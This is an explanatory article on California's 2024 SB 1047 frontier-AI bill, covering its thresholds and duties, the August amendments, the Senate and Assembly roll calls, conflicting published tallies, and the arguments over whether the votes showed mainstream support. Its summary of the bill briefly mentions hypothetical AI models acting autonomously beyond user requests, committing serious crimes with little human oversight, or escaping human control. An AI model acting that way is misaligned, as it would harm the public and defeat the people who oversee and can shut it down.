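# The legislative votes on California's SB 1047 and the argument that the bill was mainstream

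## What was SB 1047, and what did it need to become law?

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Its full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act; "frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models at a given time. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February. The Senate passed it in May and the Assembly in August, both by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29. Supporters cited the margins as evidence of broad backing across party lines, while critics continued to describe the bill as the project of a small movement preoccupied with AI disaster. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what the legislators were voting on and how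 much a vote in the California legislature shows about support for a bill.

### Which models, and which harms

The bill left almost all AI software alone. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", meaning models whose training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Fine-tuning a covered model, or training it further, would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, could have changed the operation thresholds by regulation, but not the dollar thresholds, which would only have risen with inflation. A company below the thresholds would have had to follow only a few whistleblower rules, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Guide to SB 1047*, and only another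 law could have changed that.

The bill would have required developers to guard against "critical harm", which it limited to very serious harms. The definition covered the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon to cause mass casualties. Two other kinds of harm counted if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, and acts by a model with little human oversight that would be serious crimes if a person committed them. The definition also included other harms of comparable severity. Harm did not count if the model had merely supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A biased hiring tool or a faked video of a politician would ordinarily have fallen outside the definition.

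### What developers would have had to do

Most of the duties applied before training began. The bill required a developer to secure the model against theft and tampering, and to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant halting training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had already downloaded. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol setting out how it would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. The public would have seen a redacted version, and the state's Attorney General could have asked for the full one.

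The bill would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm before releasing it, and to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model. From January 1, 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the Attorney General. The bill would have protected employees and contractors from retaliation if they took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. Operators of large computing clusters would have had fewer duties, chiefly to find out who was buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

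The Attorney General could sue to enforce the bill. The largest fines applied only if a violation had caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. These fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The developer of a model just over the bill's $100 million threshold could therefore be fined about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, plus damages. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, if the Legislature funded it.

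### The sponsors and the word "doomer"

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and a "sponsor" is usually an outside group that proposes the bill or campaigns for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and Encode Justice. Wiener was the bill's author, and Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern were coauthors. All four were Democrats, so LegiScan's *Votes*, a page on a bill-tracking site, classed SB 1047 as a partisan bill. That label is based on who put their names on the bill, not on who later voted for it.

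The sponsors did not all have the same worry. In Wiener's release, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action spoke about holding "Big Tech" to account for its power, an old theme of the American left that doesn't depend on any view about superhuman machines. Encode Justice is a youth-led group that works on AI policy more generally. The Center for AI Safety was the sponsor that drew the "doomer" label.

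A doomer is someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The word is usually dismissive. It came to be applied to the Center, a San Francisco nonprofit whose political arm is the Action Fund, largely because of a one-sentence statement the Center published in May 2023. The statement called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, who both later backed SB 1047. Opponents could therefore point to a sponsor best known for warning about human extinction. Some headlines used similar language, such as Pluribus News' *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test*. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley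 fears* (2024) reported that some critics thought the bill focused on apocalyptic, far-off scenarios at the expense of privacy and misinformation, but added that other bills dealt with those subjects. About 50 AI bills came before the Legislature that session.

The label fits the text only in part. Damage of $500 million is far short of extinction, and a legislator could support the bill out of concern about bioweapons or hacked power stations without having any opinion on whether AI might escape human control. But concern about losing control of AI did shape some of the provisions, including the shutdown duty and the clause on crimes committed by a model with little oversight. The incidents developers had to report also included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user".

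### What changed in August

The bill that reached the governor was less strict than the one the Senate had first approved. On August 15, 2024, the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the last stop before the Assembly floor, voted to advance the bill with amendments, and Wiener announced the changes the same day. They were added to the bill's text on August 19, and the Assembly amended it for the last time on August 22.

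The amended bill dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have received developers' safety certifications and charged them fees. Developers would report to the Attorney General instead. The final text kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models with the power to approve or block the agency's regulations, so some accounts go slightly too far in describing the change as the end of the bill's new regulator. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, listed the board among what the bill would create.

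Amendments also removed the July version's requirement that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which is a crime. The official digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show that an ordinary statement of compliance replaced it, and the remaining penalties were civil.

The third change replaced the legal standard of "reasonable assurance" that a developer's models would not cause critical harm with one of "reasonable care". "Reasonable assurance" can sound like a promise about outcomes. The new standard was the ordinary test in negligence law, which is based on conduct, so a developer who had taken the precautions a sensible developer would take could meet it even if something went wrong. The final text gave courts factors to weigh, including the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols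 of developers with similarly powerful models.

Tech Policy Press also noted that the amendments reduced the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before harm had occurred. The AI company Anthropic had asked for a change along these lines in a July letter, and Wiener said the amendments took the company's concerns into account. But the same amendments also went against the industry by moving the start of compulsory audits up from 2028 to 2026.

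Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments seemed "more about optics than substance" and that he still opposed the bill. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, thought some of them might make the bill more likely to pass. For interpreting the vote tallies, the timing of the amendments matters more than either view. The Senate's first and most lopsided vote, in May, came before all of these concessions, and the Assembly then amended the bill five times, so the May and August votes were on different texts.

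### How a bill becomes law in California

Article IV of the California State Assembly's *Constitution of the State of California* (2017) gives the Senate 40 members and the Assembly 80. To pass a bill, each chamber needs a majority of its whole membership in a roll call, which records how each member voted (Counsel Stack, *California Constitution*). That is 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. SB 1047 was an ordinary bill, so it did not need the two-thirds vote required for bills that spend money or take effect at once.

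A bill needs a majority of all seats, however many members vote, so one that got 40 ayes and no noes in the Assembly would fail. Being absent or not voting therefore has the same effect on whether a bill passes as voting no (CalMatters, 2024). A short tally such as 32–1 leaves out the members who did not vote.

SB 1047 began in the Senate, where it went through committees and then a floor vote, which is a vote of the whole chamber. It then went through the same stages in the Assembly. Because the Assembly amended the bill, it had to return to the Senate for concurrence, which is the first chamber's agreement to the second chamber's amendments. The Senate concurred on August 29. If it had refused, a committee from both houses would have tried to settle the differences, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*. The committee would have had little time,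 because in even-numbered years neither house may pass an ordinary bill on or after September 1.

After both houses pass a bill, the governor can sign it, veto it or take no action. He normally has 12 days, and a bill he has not returned by then becomes law without his signature. For bills passed in the rush before September 1, the deadline is September 30, according to the text in Justia's *California Constitution*. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 one day before that deadline. His main stated objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost without considering how people used them.

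The Legislature can override a veto if two thirds of each house's members, 54 in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, vote to pass the bill again. Here too, an absence has the same effect as a no vote. The Senate's 30 votes for concurrence would have been enough. The Assembly's 48 votes for passage were six short, so an override would have needed votes from at least six members who had not supported the bill. California Globe reported that the Legislature's joint rules give the houses 60 days to consider a veto, not counting days in joint recess. The Legislature had already finished its regular work for the year when Newsom sent his veto message, and the two-year session expired on November 30 without an override.

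### Timeline

The vote counts below come from the Legislature's log of actions on the bill, as reproduced in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Fortune (2024) and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener each published a different count on the day of the Assembly vote.

| Date (2024) | Event | Official tally |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Wiener introduced the bill in the Senate | |
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee approved it | 9–0 |
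| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee approved it | 11–0 |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee approved it, with amendments | 5–0 |
| May 21 | Senate passed the bill | 32–1 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee approved it, with amendments | 8–0 |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee approved it, with amendments | 9–1 |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee approved it, with the main amendments | 11–3 |
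| August 19 | Those amendments entered the text | |
| August 22 | Assembly amended the bill for the last time | |
| August 28 | Assembly passed the bill | 48–16 |
| August 29 | Senate concurred in the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| September 9 | The bill went to the governor | |
| September 29 | Newsom vetoed the bill | |

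## Who voted for the bill, who voted against, and who did not vote?

Most of the votes for SB 1047 came from Democrats. In the Assembly, where the bill needed 41 votes, 46 Democrats and two Republicans voted for it. Democrats also held enough Senate seats to pass it there without Republican votes. At least one Republican senator probably voted for it in May, but the Senate's August vote may have followed party lines exactly.

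### The Assembly vote of August 28

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, with 15 members not voting and one of the 80 seats vacant. The Assembly's roll calls list members by name but not by party, so the party split below comes from matching names to parties.

| | Aye | No | Not voting | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 | 62 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 | 17 |
| Total | 48 | 16 | 15 | 79 |

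Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron are the two Republicans listed as voting for the bill on FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Mathis argued on the floor that it was time for big technology companies to follow some rules, and warned about power and water systems going down. His warning is close to the bill's focus on attacks on critical infrastructure.

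Almost half of the no votes came from seven Democrats: Jasmeet Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. Assembly members from the industry's home region were split. Low represented part of Silicon Valley, but Marc Berman, whose district included Palo Alto, voted aye, as did both of San Francisco's members, Matt Haney and Phil Ting.

About three quarters of the Assembly's Democrats voted for the bill, although some of the best-known members of their party opposed it. KQED reported that the bill's opponents had won the help of three members of Congress from the Bay Area: Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Pelosi published an open letter in August calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

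The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) lists two of the 15 members who did not vote, Democrats Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, as on leave because of illness. The other 13 had answered the attendance roll that morning. Six were Republicans and seven were Democrats: Tasha Boerner, Wendy Carrillo, Corey Jackson, Stephanie Nguyen, Sharon Quirk-Silva, Freddie Rodriguez and Carlos Villapudua. Some of the 13 may have left the chamber before the vote, which came late in the afternoon, while others may have preferred not to take a side. A roll call doesn't distinguish between the two, so it would be a mistake to count all of them as opponents.

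### The Senate vote in May

The Senate's 32–1 vote on May 21 was the most lopsided of the three floor votes and came after almost no discussion. The Senate had set a target of 110 bills that day and reached SB 1047 after the dinner break. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Floor* (2024), Wiener gave a short speech and no other senator asked to speak. The next bill, on thick plastic grocery bags, drew remarks or questions from three senators besides its author.

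Wiener presented the bill as basic precautions for models more powerful than any that then existed. He said California had to step in because Congress was not acting and the future of President Biden's executive order on AI was in doubt. He named AI safety organizations, some AI startups and the Los Angeles Chamber of Commerce as supporters. Before the Senate voted, he told senators he was willing to change the text and promised that, once the bill reached the Assembly, he would keep taking suggestions from startups and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify.

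Seven senators did not vote, by LegiScan's count. The CalMatters transcript has a placeholder instead of the names, so it does not identify the senator who cast the single no. The bill received 32 ayes, and Democrats held 32 of the 40 seats in May, so the ayes could all have come from Democrats only if every Democrat voted for it. Ben Allen, a Democrat, did not answer when the secretary called the roll on other bills shortly before and after SB 1047. If he missed this vote too, at least one Republican must have voted aye.

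Republicans had been more cautious in the Senate Appropriations Committee, which approved the bill 5–0 on May 16. All five ayes came from Democrats, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). The committee's two Republicans, Kelly Seyarto and Senate Republican leader Brian Jones, did not vote.

Other committee tallies had similar gaps. No legislator voted no in the first four committee votes to advance the bill, three in the Senate and one in the Assembly, but LegiScan's figures show 12 votes not cast. These may include ordinary absences, since legislators often have to be in two hearings at once. Even so, "no recorded opposition" describes the bill's early progress more accurately than "unanimous support".

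### Did Republican support survive the summer?

No committee member voted against the bill until July, when one member of the Assembly Judiciary Committee did. On August 15 the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill 11–3, and KQED reported that the vote followed party lines. Two weeks later the bill returned to the Senate for concurrence, where nine senators voted against it, up from one in the earlier Senate vote.

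The concurrence vote also took place without debate. Wiener was the only speaker in CalMatters' *Senate Floor* transcript. He told colleagues that the Assembly had "significantly narrowed requirements imposed on developers", briefly listed the main changes, and asked for an aye vote.

The official result was 30–9, with one senator not voting. Democrats held 31 seats and Republicans nine, because Marie Alvarado-Gil had switched from the Democrats to the Republicans earlier in August. The tally fits a party-line vote with one Democrat not voting, but it would also fit a vote in which some Democrats voted no and some Republicans aye. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener called the vote bipartisan. If it was, at least one Republican voted aye and at least two Democrats voted no or didn't vote.

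The bill lost only two ayes between the Senate's May vote (32–1) and its August vote (30–9). Most of the change came from senators who had not voted in May but did in August, as the number not voting fell from seven to one. At least one senator must also have moved from aye to no, because nine voted no in August and only eight had not voted aye in May.

Taken with the Assembly's figures, this suggests that Republican support for SB 1047 was never large and had become very small by the end of August. The biggest change was that Republicans who had not voted in the early votes were now voting no.

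No votes in the Senate rose from one in May to nine in August, even though the bill had been weakened in between. Senators may have been reacting to the summer's campaign against the bill, or may have paid it more attention once it was close to becoming law. A senator could in principle also have voted no on concurrence because they preferred the stricter text, but doing so put the whole bill at risk with two days left before the Legislature's deadline.

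### Why published counts differ

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48–16, according to the official record, but four other counts were published that week. Fortune, LAist's *California’s big AI regulation bill* and the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) all gave 41–9. Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024) gave 41–7, and a count of 45–15 also appeared in the press. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced a "bipartisan 49-15 vote" in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*.

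| Assembly count | Where it appeared | Votes cast | Ayes as a share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41–7 | Bloomberg Law | 48 | 85% |
| 41–9 | Fortune, LAist, Los Angeles Times | 50 | 82% |
| 45–15 | Other press reports | 60 | 75% |
| 49–15 | Senator Scott Wiener's office | 64 | 77% |
| 48–16 | Official record | 64 | 75% |

These counts were most likely taken at different moments during the same vote. Two of them have exactly 41 ayes, the minimum for passage. Reporters who recorded the result as soon as the bill had its majority would have missed everyone who voted afterward. Later reports did not always give more complete counts. Fortune published 41–9 at 5:19 p.m. California time on the day of the vote, while Bloomberg Law was still giving the smaller count of 41–7 late the next morning.

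Wiener's figure needs a different explanation, because it and the official count both total 64 votes. One member changing from aye to no would account for the difference. The Assembly allowed members to change their votes after a roll call. Its Journal for the same day records that Josh Lowenthal changed from "Aye" to "Not Voting" on SB 1371, an alcohol bill, with the unanimous consent of the house.

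The Senate's count probably also changed after it was announced. Steven Bradford, who was presiding, announced the concurrence vote as 29–9, and both Wiener's office and Bloomberg Law used that figure. The official history has 30–9, which suggests that one senator added an aye later.

The Assembly vote was 48–16, though sources differ by one page on where the Journal records it. The bill's official history places the vote on page 6719, while the edition that the Assembly corrected in December 2024 has it on page 6718. Another version, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), has page numbers one higher than the corrected edition's, which would explain the mismatch.

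The bill passed under either count, but the 41–9 count gives a misleading picture of the vote. It makes passage look narrower than it was, as if the bill had received only the minimum number of votes needed. It also makes the opposition look weaker, with nine noes instead of 16. The official count is the better measure of both.

### How close was the bill to a veto-proof majority?

The Senate's 30 ayes would have been enough to override a veto, but the Assembly's 48 were six short. An override needs two thirds of all 80 Assembly seats, including the vacant one. The 48 ayes were three quarters of the 64 votes cast but only 60 percent of the seats.

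Democrats alone could have supplied the missing votes. Nine of them had not voted in August, and six of those nine would have been enough, even if every member who voted no had done so again. Support from Cervantes and Ortega, the two members absent because of illness, would have brought the total only to 50. At least four other members who had not voted or had voted no would also have had to vote yes.

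With 62 seats in the Assembly and 31 in the Senate, Democrats could have overridden the veto without any Republican votes. But they would have had to overrule a governor of their own party, and some who voted for the bill in August might not have been willing to do that. The August tallies therefore show only the minimum number of additional votes supporters would have needed.

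## How did each side use the votes, and what did the veto do to the argument?

Supporters cited the votes to show that SB 1047 had broad backing. Critics replied that legislators had listened to a small movement, and that nearly everyone else with a stake in AI opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed the bill, as the critics wanted, but he agreed with its supporters that California should act before a catastrophe happened.

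### The charge that supporters were answering

As early as April 2024, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued that the bill seemed designed to satisfy "a small group of people" who thought the spread of AI threatened humanity's existence. He called its references to lawbreaking models and escaping software "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". The economics blog Marginal Revolution published his comments as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*.

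By August, Ball was blaming effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry that AI could end human life. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, an article for the news site Pirate Wires, he argued that the Center for AI Safety belonged to this movement and had drafted the bill "in all but name". The Center had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder. Ball also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given $500,000 to a housing group that sponsored one of Wiener's earlier bills.

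Other critics were blunter. The newsletter From the New World, in *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, accused "unscientific Doomer billionaires" of paying the Center's salaries. The Stack's *California pushes forward with AI regulations targeting Big Tech* quoted a critic who blamed "a handful of delusional think tanks". The most prominent of these criticisms was The Economist's August 2024 editorial *Regulators are focusing on real AI risks over theoretical ones. Good*, which said the bill rested mostly on a "quasi-religious belief" that AI could cause large-scale catastrophe. The Economist liked the whistleblower protections but urged a veto, arguing that governments already control the materials needed for nuclear and biological weapons, and that legislators should deal first with existing harms such as biased hiring tools.

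Critics claimed that the AI safety movement had written the bill and that few people outside the movement wanted it. The first claim is largely true, and supporters did not hide it. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author counts himself part of the movement, credited the three sponsors with many of the bill's specifics. He wrote that Economic Security California Action was not part of "our conspiracy", and that someone had apparently made a deal to combine its CalCompute plan with the safety movement's wish list. Supporters used the votes to answer the second claim.

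### What supporters said about the tallies

The day after the Senate's 32–1 vote, Economic Security California Action (2024) announced that the bill had "broad bipartisan support". Its director, Teri Olle, said public demand had prevailed over heavy pushback from the tech industry. Support in the Senate was broad, but it may have included only one or two Republicans.

Wiener cited the votes in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), which he sent to Representative Zoe Lofgren on August 11. In the same letter, he complained that some opponents dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" worried about science fiction. He replied that the bill dealt with "very tangible risks" such as new pathogens and cyberattacks on the power grid, and that concern about these was widespread among national security experts.

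Later in the letter, Wiener cited the votes to show that the Legislature had examined the bill properly. Lofgren had written that the bill was moving quickly, and Wiener answered that it had already passed five committees and one floor vote "by wide margins, at times with bipartisan support". He did not claim that the tallies proved the view of AI risk behind the bill was widely shared. The committee hearings are better evidence of careful examination than the Senate floor vote, since no senator except Wiener spoke on the bill on the floor.

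Supporters made stronger claims after the Assembly vote. In his office's release, Senator Scott Wiener called SB 1047 a "light touch, commonsense measure" that would turn the largest companies' voluntary promises into law. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said the "bipartisan floor vote in both houses" showed that lawmakers understood what was at stake. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said the vast majority of Californians supported the bill and that it was "great to see lawmakers agree".

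Calvin also made an argument that did not depend on counting votes. In KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, he said people could support the bill without finding it plausible that an AI would wake up and kill everyone, because concern about cyberattacks or biological weapons was enough. Devon Mathis, a Republican, gave a reason of this kind on the Assembly floor.

The boldest uses of the vote tallies came after the veto. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the three sponsors listed "the California legislature" as part of a "broad bipartisan coalition", alongside scientists, unions and voters. This counted the whole Legislature as a supporter, although 25 members had voted no in August. Astral Codex Ten claimed the support of about 65 percent of Californians and "an even higher proportion of the state legislature". The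 claim about the legislature holds only if members who did not vote are excluded. The 78 ayes in the two August votes were 76 percent of the votes cast, but 65 percent of the Legislature's 120 seats.

None of these supporters used the phrase "mainstream, not fringe", which summarizes their argument. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, came closest. He wrote, in a statement that the blogger Zvi reproduced, that the bill had begun to move the conversation about AI safety "into the mainstream, where it belongs". This claim is more modest than the one about the Legislature, because it implies that AI safety had not been mainstream before.

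### Did legislators hear only one side?

Ball attributed the bill's easy progress to legislators who, "not knowing any better", had turned to AI safety groups for guidance, partly because "they were the only ones who showed up". He contrasted California with the US Senate, which from late 2023 held forums with more than 150 people from universities, startups, large companies, unions and elsewhere. The Senate group's report in May 2024 largely advised against rushing into heavy regulation. He described Sacramento as an "ideological monoculture" in what was effectively a one-party state. If he was right, a lopsided vote could simply mean that legislators had heard few other opinions.

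This explanation works better for the Senate's vote in May than for the Assembly's in August, because by August the opponents had spoken up. Pelosi and eight other members of Congress had publicly opposed the bill, and OpenAI had written a letter against it. According to the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren and Representative Anna Eshoo also wrote to the Assembly's Speaker, Robert Rivas, nine days before the vote. Forty-eight Assembly members voted for the bill anyway. Ball could still reply that the objections came too late to change the bill's basic design, which he thought had survived every round of amendments.

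### Both sides claimed the mainstream

The opponents also had prominent politicians on their side. The eight House members who wrote to Newsom on August 15 were all California Democrats: Lofgren, Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quoted their complaint that the bill concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored harms such as misinformation and deepfakes. They also argued that the science of testing AI for danger was still at a very early stage. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* reported that San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, a longtime ally of Wiener, had written that the bill needed more work.

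Supporters tried to portray these politicians as the ones out of step with voters. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi cited polls to tell Pelosi and the eight members that their opposition was in "stark contrast" to what their constituents wanted. Gandhi also told them that their arguments echoed the industry's.

Opponents also claimed broad support. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* describes the groups behind it as coming "from across the ideological spectrum". The table lists some of the main names on each side.

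| | For the bill | Against the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Lawrence Lessig, Stuart Russell | Fei-Fei Li, Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Ion Stoica |
| AI companies | xAI; Anthropic, with reservations | Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| Startups and investors | Imbue, Magic.dev, Notion | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and hundreds of startups that signed their letters |
| Unions and nonprofits | SAG-AFTRA (actors), SEIU (service workers), National Organization for Women | Mozilla, R Street Institute |
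| Democrats outside the Legislature | None on the sponsors' list | Nancy Pelosi, eight House members, London Breed |

Neither the bill's academic supporters nor its academic opponents look like a fringe. Bengio (2024) called the bill "a positive and reasonable step" in an opinion piece for Fortune, and Li attacked it in another. From the New World described Li, Stoica and Ng as "mainstream academics", while Ball described Hinton and Bengio as part of "a handful" who lent the safety movement credibility. Ball wrote that hundreds of academic researchers had called the bill unworkable, and the sponsors counted more than 70 who supported it. These numbers are a poor guide to what researchers in general thought, because they show only how many people each campaign could find.

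The sponsors counted more than 120 employees of leading AI companies who supported the bill, including some at companies that opposed it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quoted their view that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm.

Each side also accused the other's experts of having a financial interest. Supporters pointed out that Li had founded a startup with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that campaigned hardest against the bill. Critics pointed out that Hendrycks had co-founded a company that might have sold compliance services under the bill. He then announced he would give up his stake.

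A bigger problem for the word "doomer" is that belief in AI catastrophe did not reliably predict who supported the bill. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, but his company opposed SB 1047. Encode Justice recruited more than 100 SAG-AFTRA members to support the bill, and Ball wrote after the veto, in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, that some of them dismissed the possibility of catastrophe altogether. He thought they supported the bill because they disliked AI.

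Ball meant this as a criticism, and it weakens the supporters' list. An endorsement from someone who would welcome almost any restriction on AI is little evidence that this bill was well designed. But his point also undercuts the claim that only doomers wanted the bill.

Some opponents of SB 1047 supported AI regulation. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, told Roll Call that his organization wanted AI rules and thought California could lead in writing them. He objected that under the bill, someone who released an open model after proper testing might still be liable if another person modified it and caused harm.

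### Newsom's reasons

Newsom objected to the bill's design. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules that took account of whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

In his veto message, Newsom did not treat catastrophic risk as a fringe concern. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for "a major catastrophe" before acting, and he said he disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve". He also accepted that California might have to act alone. On the same day, he ordered state agencies to expand their work on the risks of catastrophic events. Some of his language was closer to the critics', such as his call for rules based on "empirical evidence and science"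 and his praise for bills on "specific, known risks". He did not mention doomers or the size of the votes in the message.

Several opponents welcomed the veto for reasons Newsom had not given. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, thanked him for choosing economic growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline". Pelosi thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", although Newsom had just criticized the bill for leaving small models out. Lofgren praised the veto in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats and repeated that AI safety was a federal matter.

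A commentary from the think tank AEI suggested that the veto might mark a turn away from a "once-dominant narrative" of existential and catastrophic risk. That reading is hard to reconcile with Newsom's veto message. "Once-dominant" is also an odd description of a view that other opponents had called the obsession of a few think tanks.

### Did lobbying defeat a popular bill?

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in oversight of "massive corporations". He complained that Newsom had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also complained that Newsom had not raised these points while there was still time to change the bill. But he was glad that Newsom agreed the risks were real. Wiener mentioned the bill's support from Hollywood, women's groups and young activists,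 but not the vote margins.

Olle said that the bill's failure demonstrated the power of the "deep pocketed tech industry" and exposed a "dangerous disconnect" between the public interest and policy. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* used the Legislature's approval to make the same case, arguing that the bill had "sailed through" despite fierce opposition before Newsom gave in to Silicon Valley. Before the veto, supporters had cited the votes mainly to show that the bill had support. Afterward, they also used the votes to argue that something other than the bill's merits had defeated it.

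Some evidence suggests that the bill's opponents had influence with Newsom. Transformer noted that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist, and that Ron Conway, an investor close to both Newsom and Pelosi, had reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. Astral Codex Ten added that Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive the 2021 recall election. This shows that opponents had access to the governor and that he had reasons to listen to them, but not what changed his mind or whether he ever intended to sign.

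Supporters also argued that Newsom's stated reasons could not be his real ones. Zvi pointed out that Newsom had worried about the bill's "chilling effect" only weeks before objecting that it covered too few models. Astral Codex Ten thought that nobody had opposed the bill for being too easy on small models. This is a good argument against one of Newsom's reasons, but opponents had been giving his other main reason all summer. Ng had told KQED that the law should deal with "concrete risks of actual applications", and R Street's coalition had complained that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Newsom may have been sincerely persuaded by them. Not every supporter doubted him, at least in public. Jack Clark of Anthropic called it "welcome news" that the governor also wanted to find the right rules.

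Ball predicted in August that if the bill failed, Wiener and "the doomers" would blame "shadowy billionaires" and "dark money". They gave roughly the explanation he predicted, but that doesn't make it wrong.

A better reply is that supporters lobbied too. The sponsors reported that more than 4,000 people called the governor's office in September to ask him to sign the bill, and that more than 7,000 signed a petition. *California's AI Act Vetoed*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, described the lobbying on both sides as so intense that Newsom said the bill "had created its own weather system".

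Vetoes are also fairly common in California. According to CalMatters, Newsom vetoed nearly 16 percent of the 1,200 bills that the Legislature passed in 2024. A governor's veto of a bill that legislators supported therefore needs no special explanation, although lobbying may still have been the reason for this one.

The two sides then disagreed about what supporters should do. Ball proposed splitting the bill into smaller parts, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency rules, and warned the safety movement against an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation. Astral Codex Ten was open to such an alliance. It argued that supporters had already watered the bill down a good deal and that the big technology companies had ignored the concessions.

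## Does a wide margin show that a bill had mainstream support?

A wide margin does not by itself show mainstream support, because California legislators pass most bills by wide margins. SB 1047's margin in the Assembly was narrow compared with those of other bills passed that day. Polls are better evidence of what the public thought, and the ones that gave voters both sides' arguments found about 60 percent in favor. Several states have since passed laws on the largest AI developers, which suggests that severe AI harm has become a normal subject for legislation, though those laws mostly require less of developers than SB 1047 would have.

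### How SB 1047 compared with other bills that day

Most bills passed easily in the California State Assembly on August 28, 2024, according to the Assembly's Journal. The median was 76 ayes among the first 162 bills it approved that day, counting Senate bills it passed and Assembly bills on which it accepted the Senate's changes. No member voted against 109 of them, and 56 received 77 ayes, one from every member who had answered the morning attendance roll. SB 1047 received 48 ayes, the fewest of the 162. The next lowest were AB 2801, on tenancy, and AB 2347, on summary court proceedings, with 52 each.

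Most of these bills dealt with uncontroversial matters such as pet insurance, horse racing and farmers' markets. A fairer comparison is with bills that divided the parties. All 17 Republicans voted against SB 1337, an elections bill, but it still got 55 ayes, seven more than SB 1047, because nearly all Democrats voted for it.

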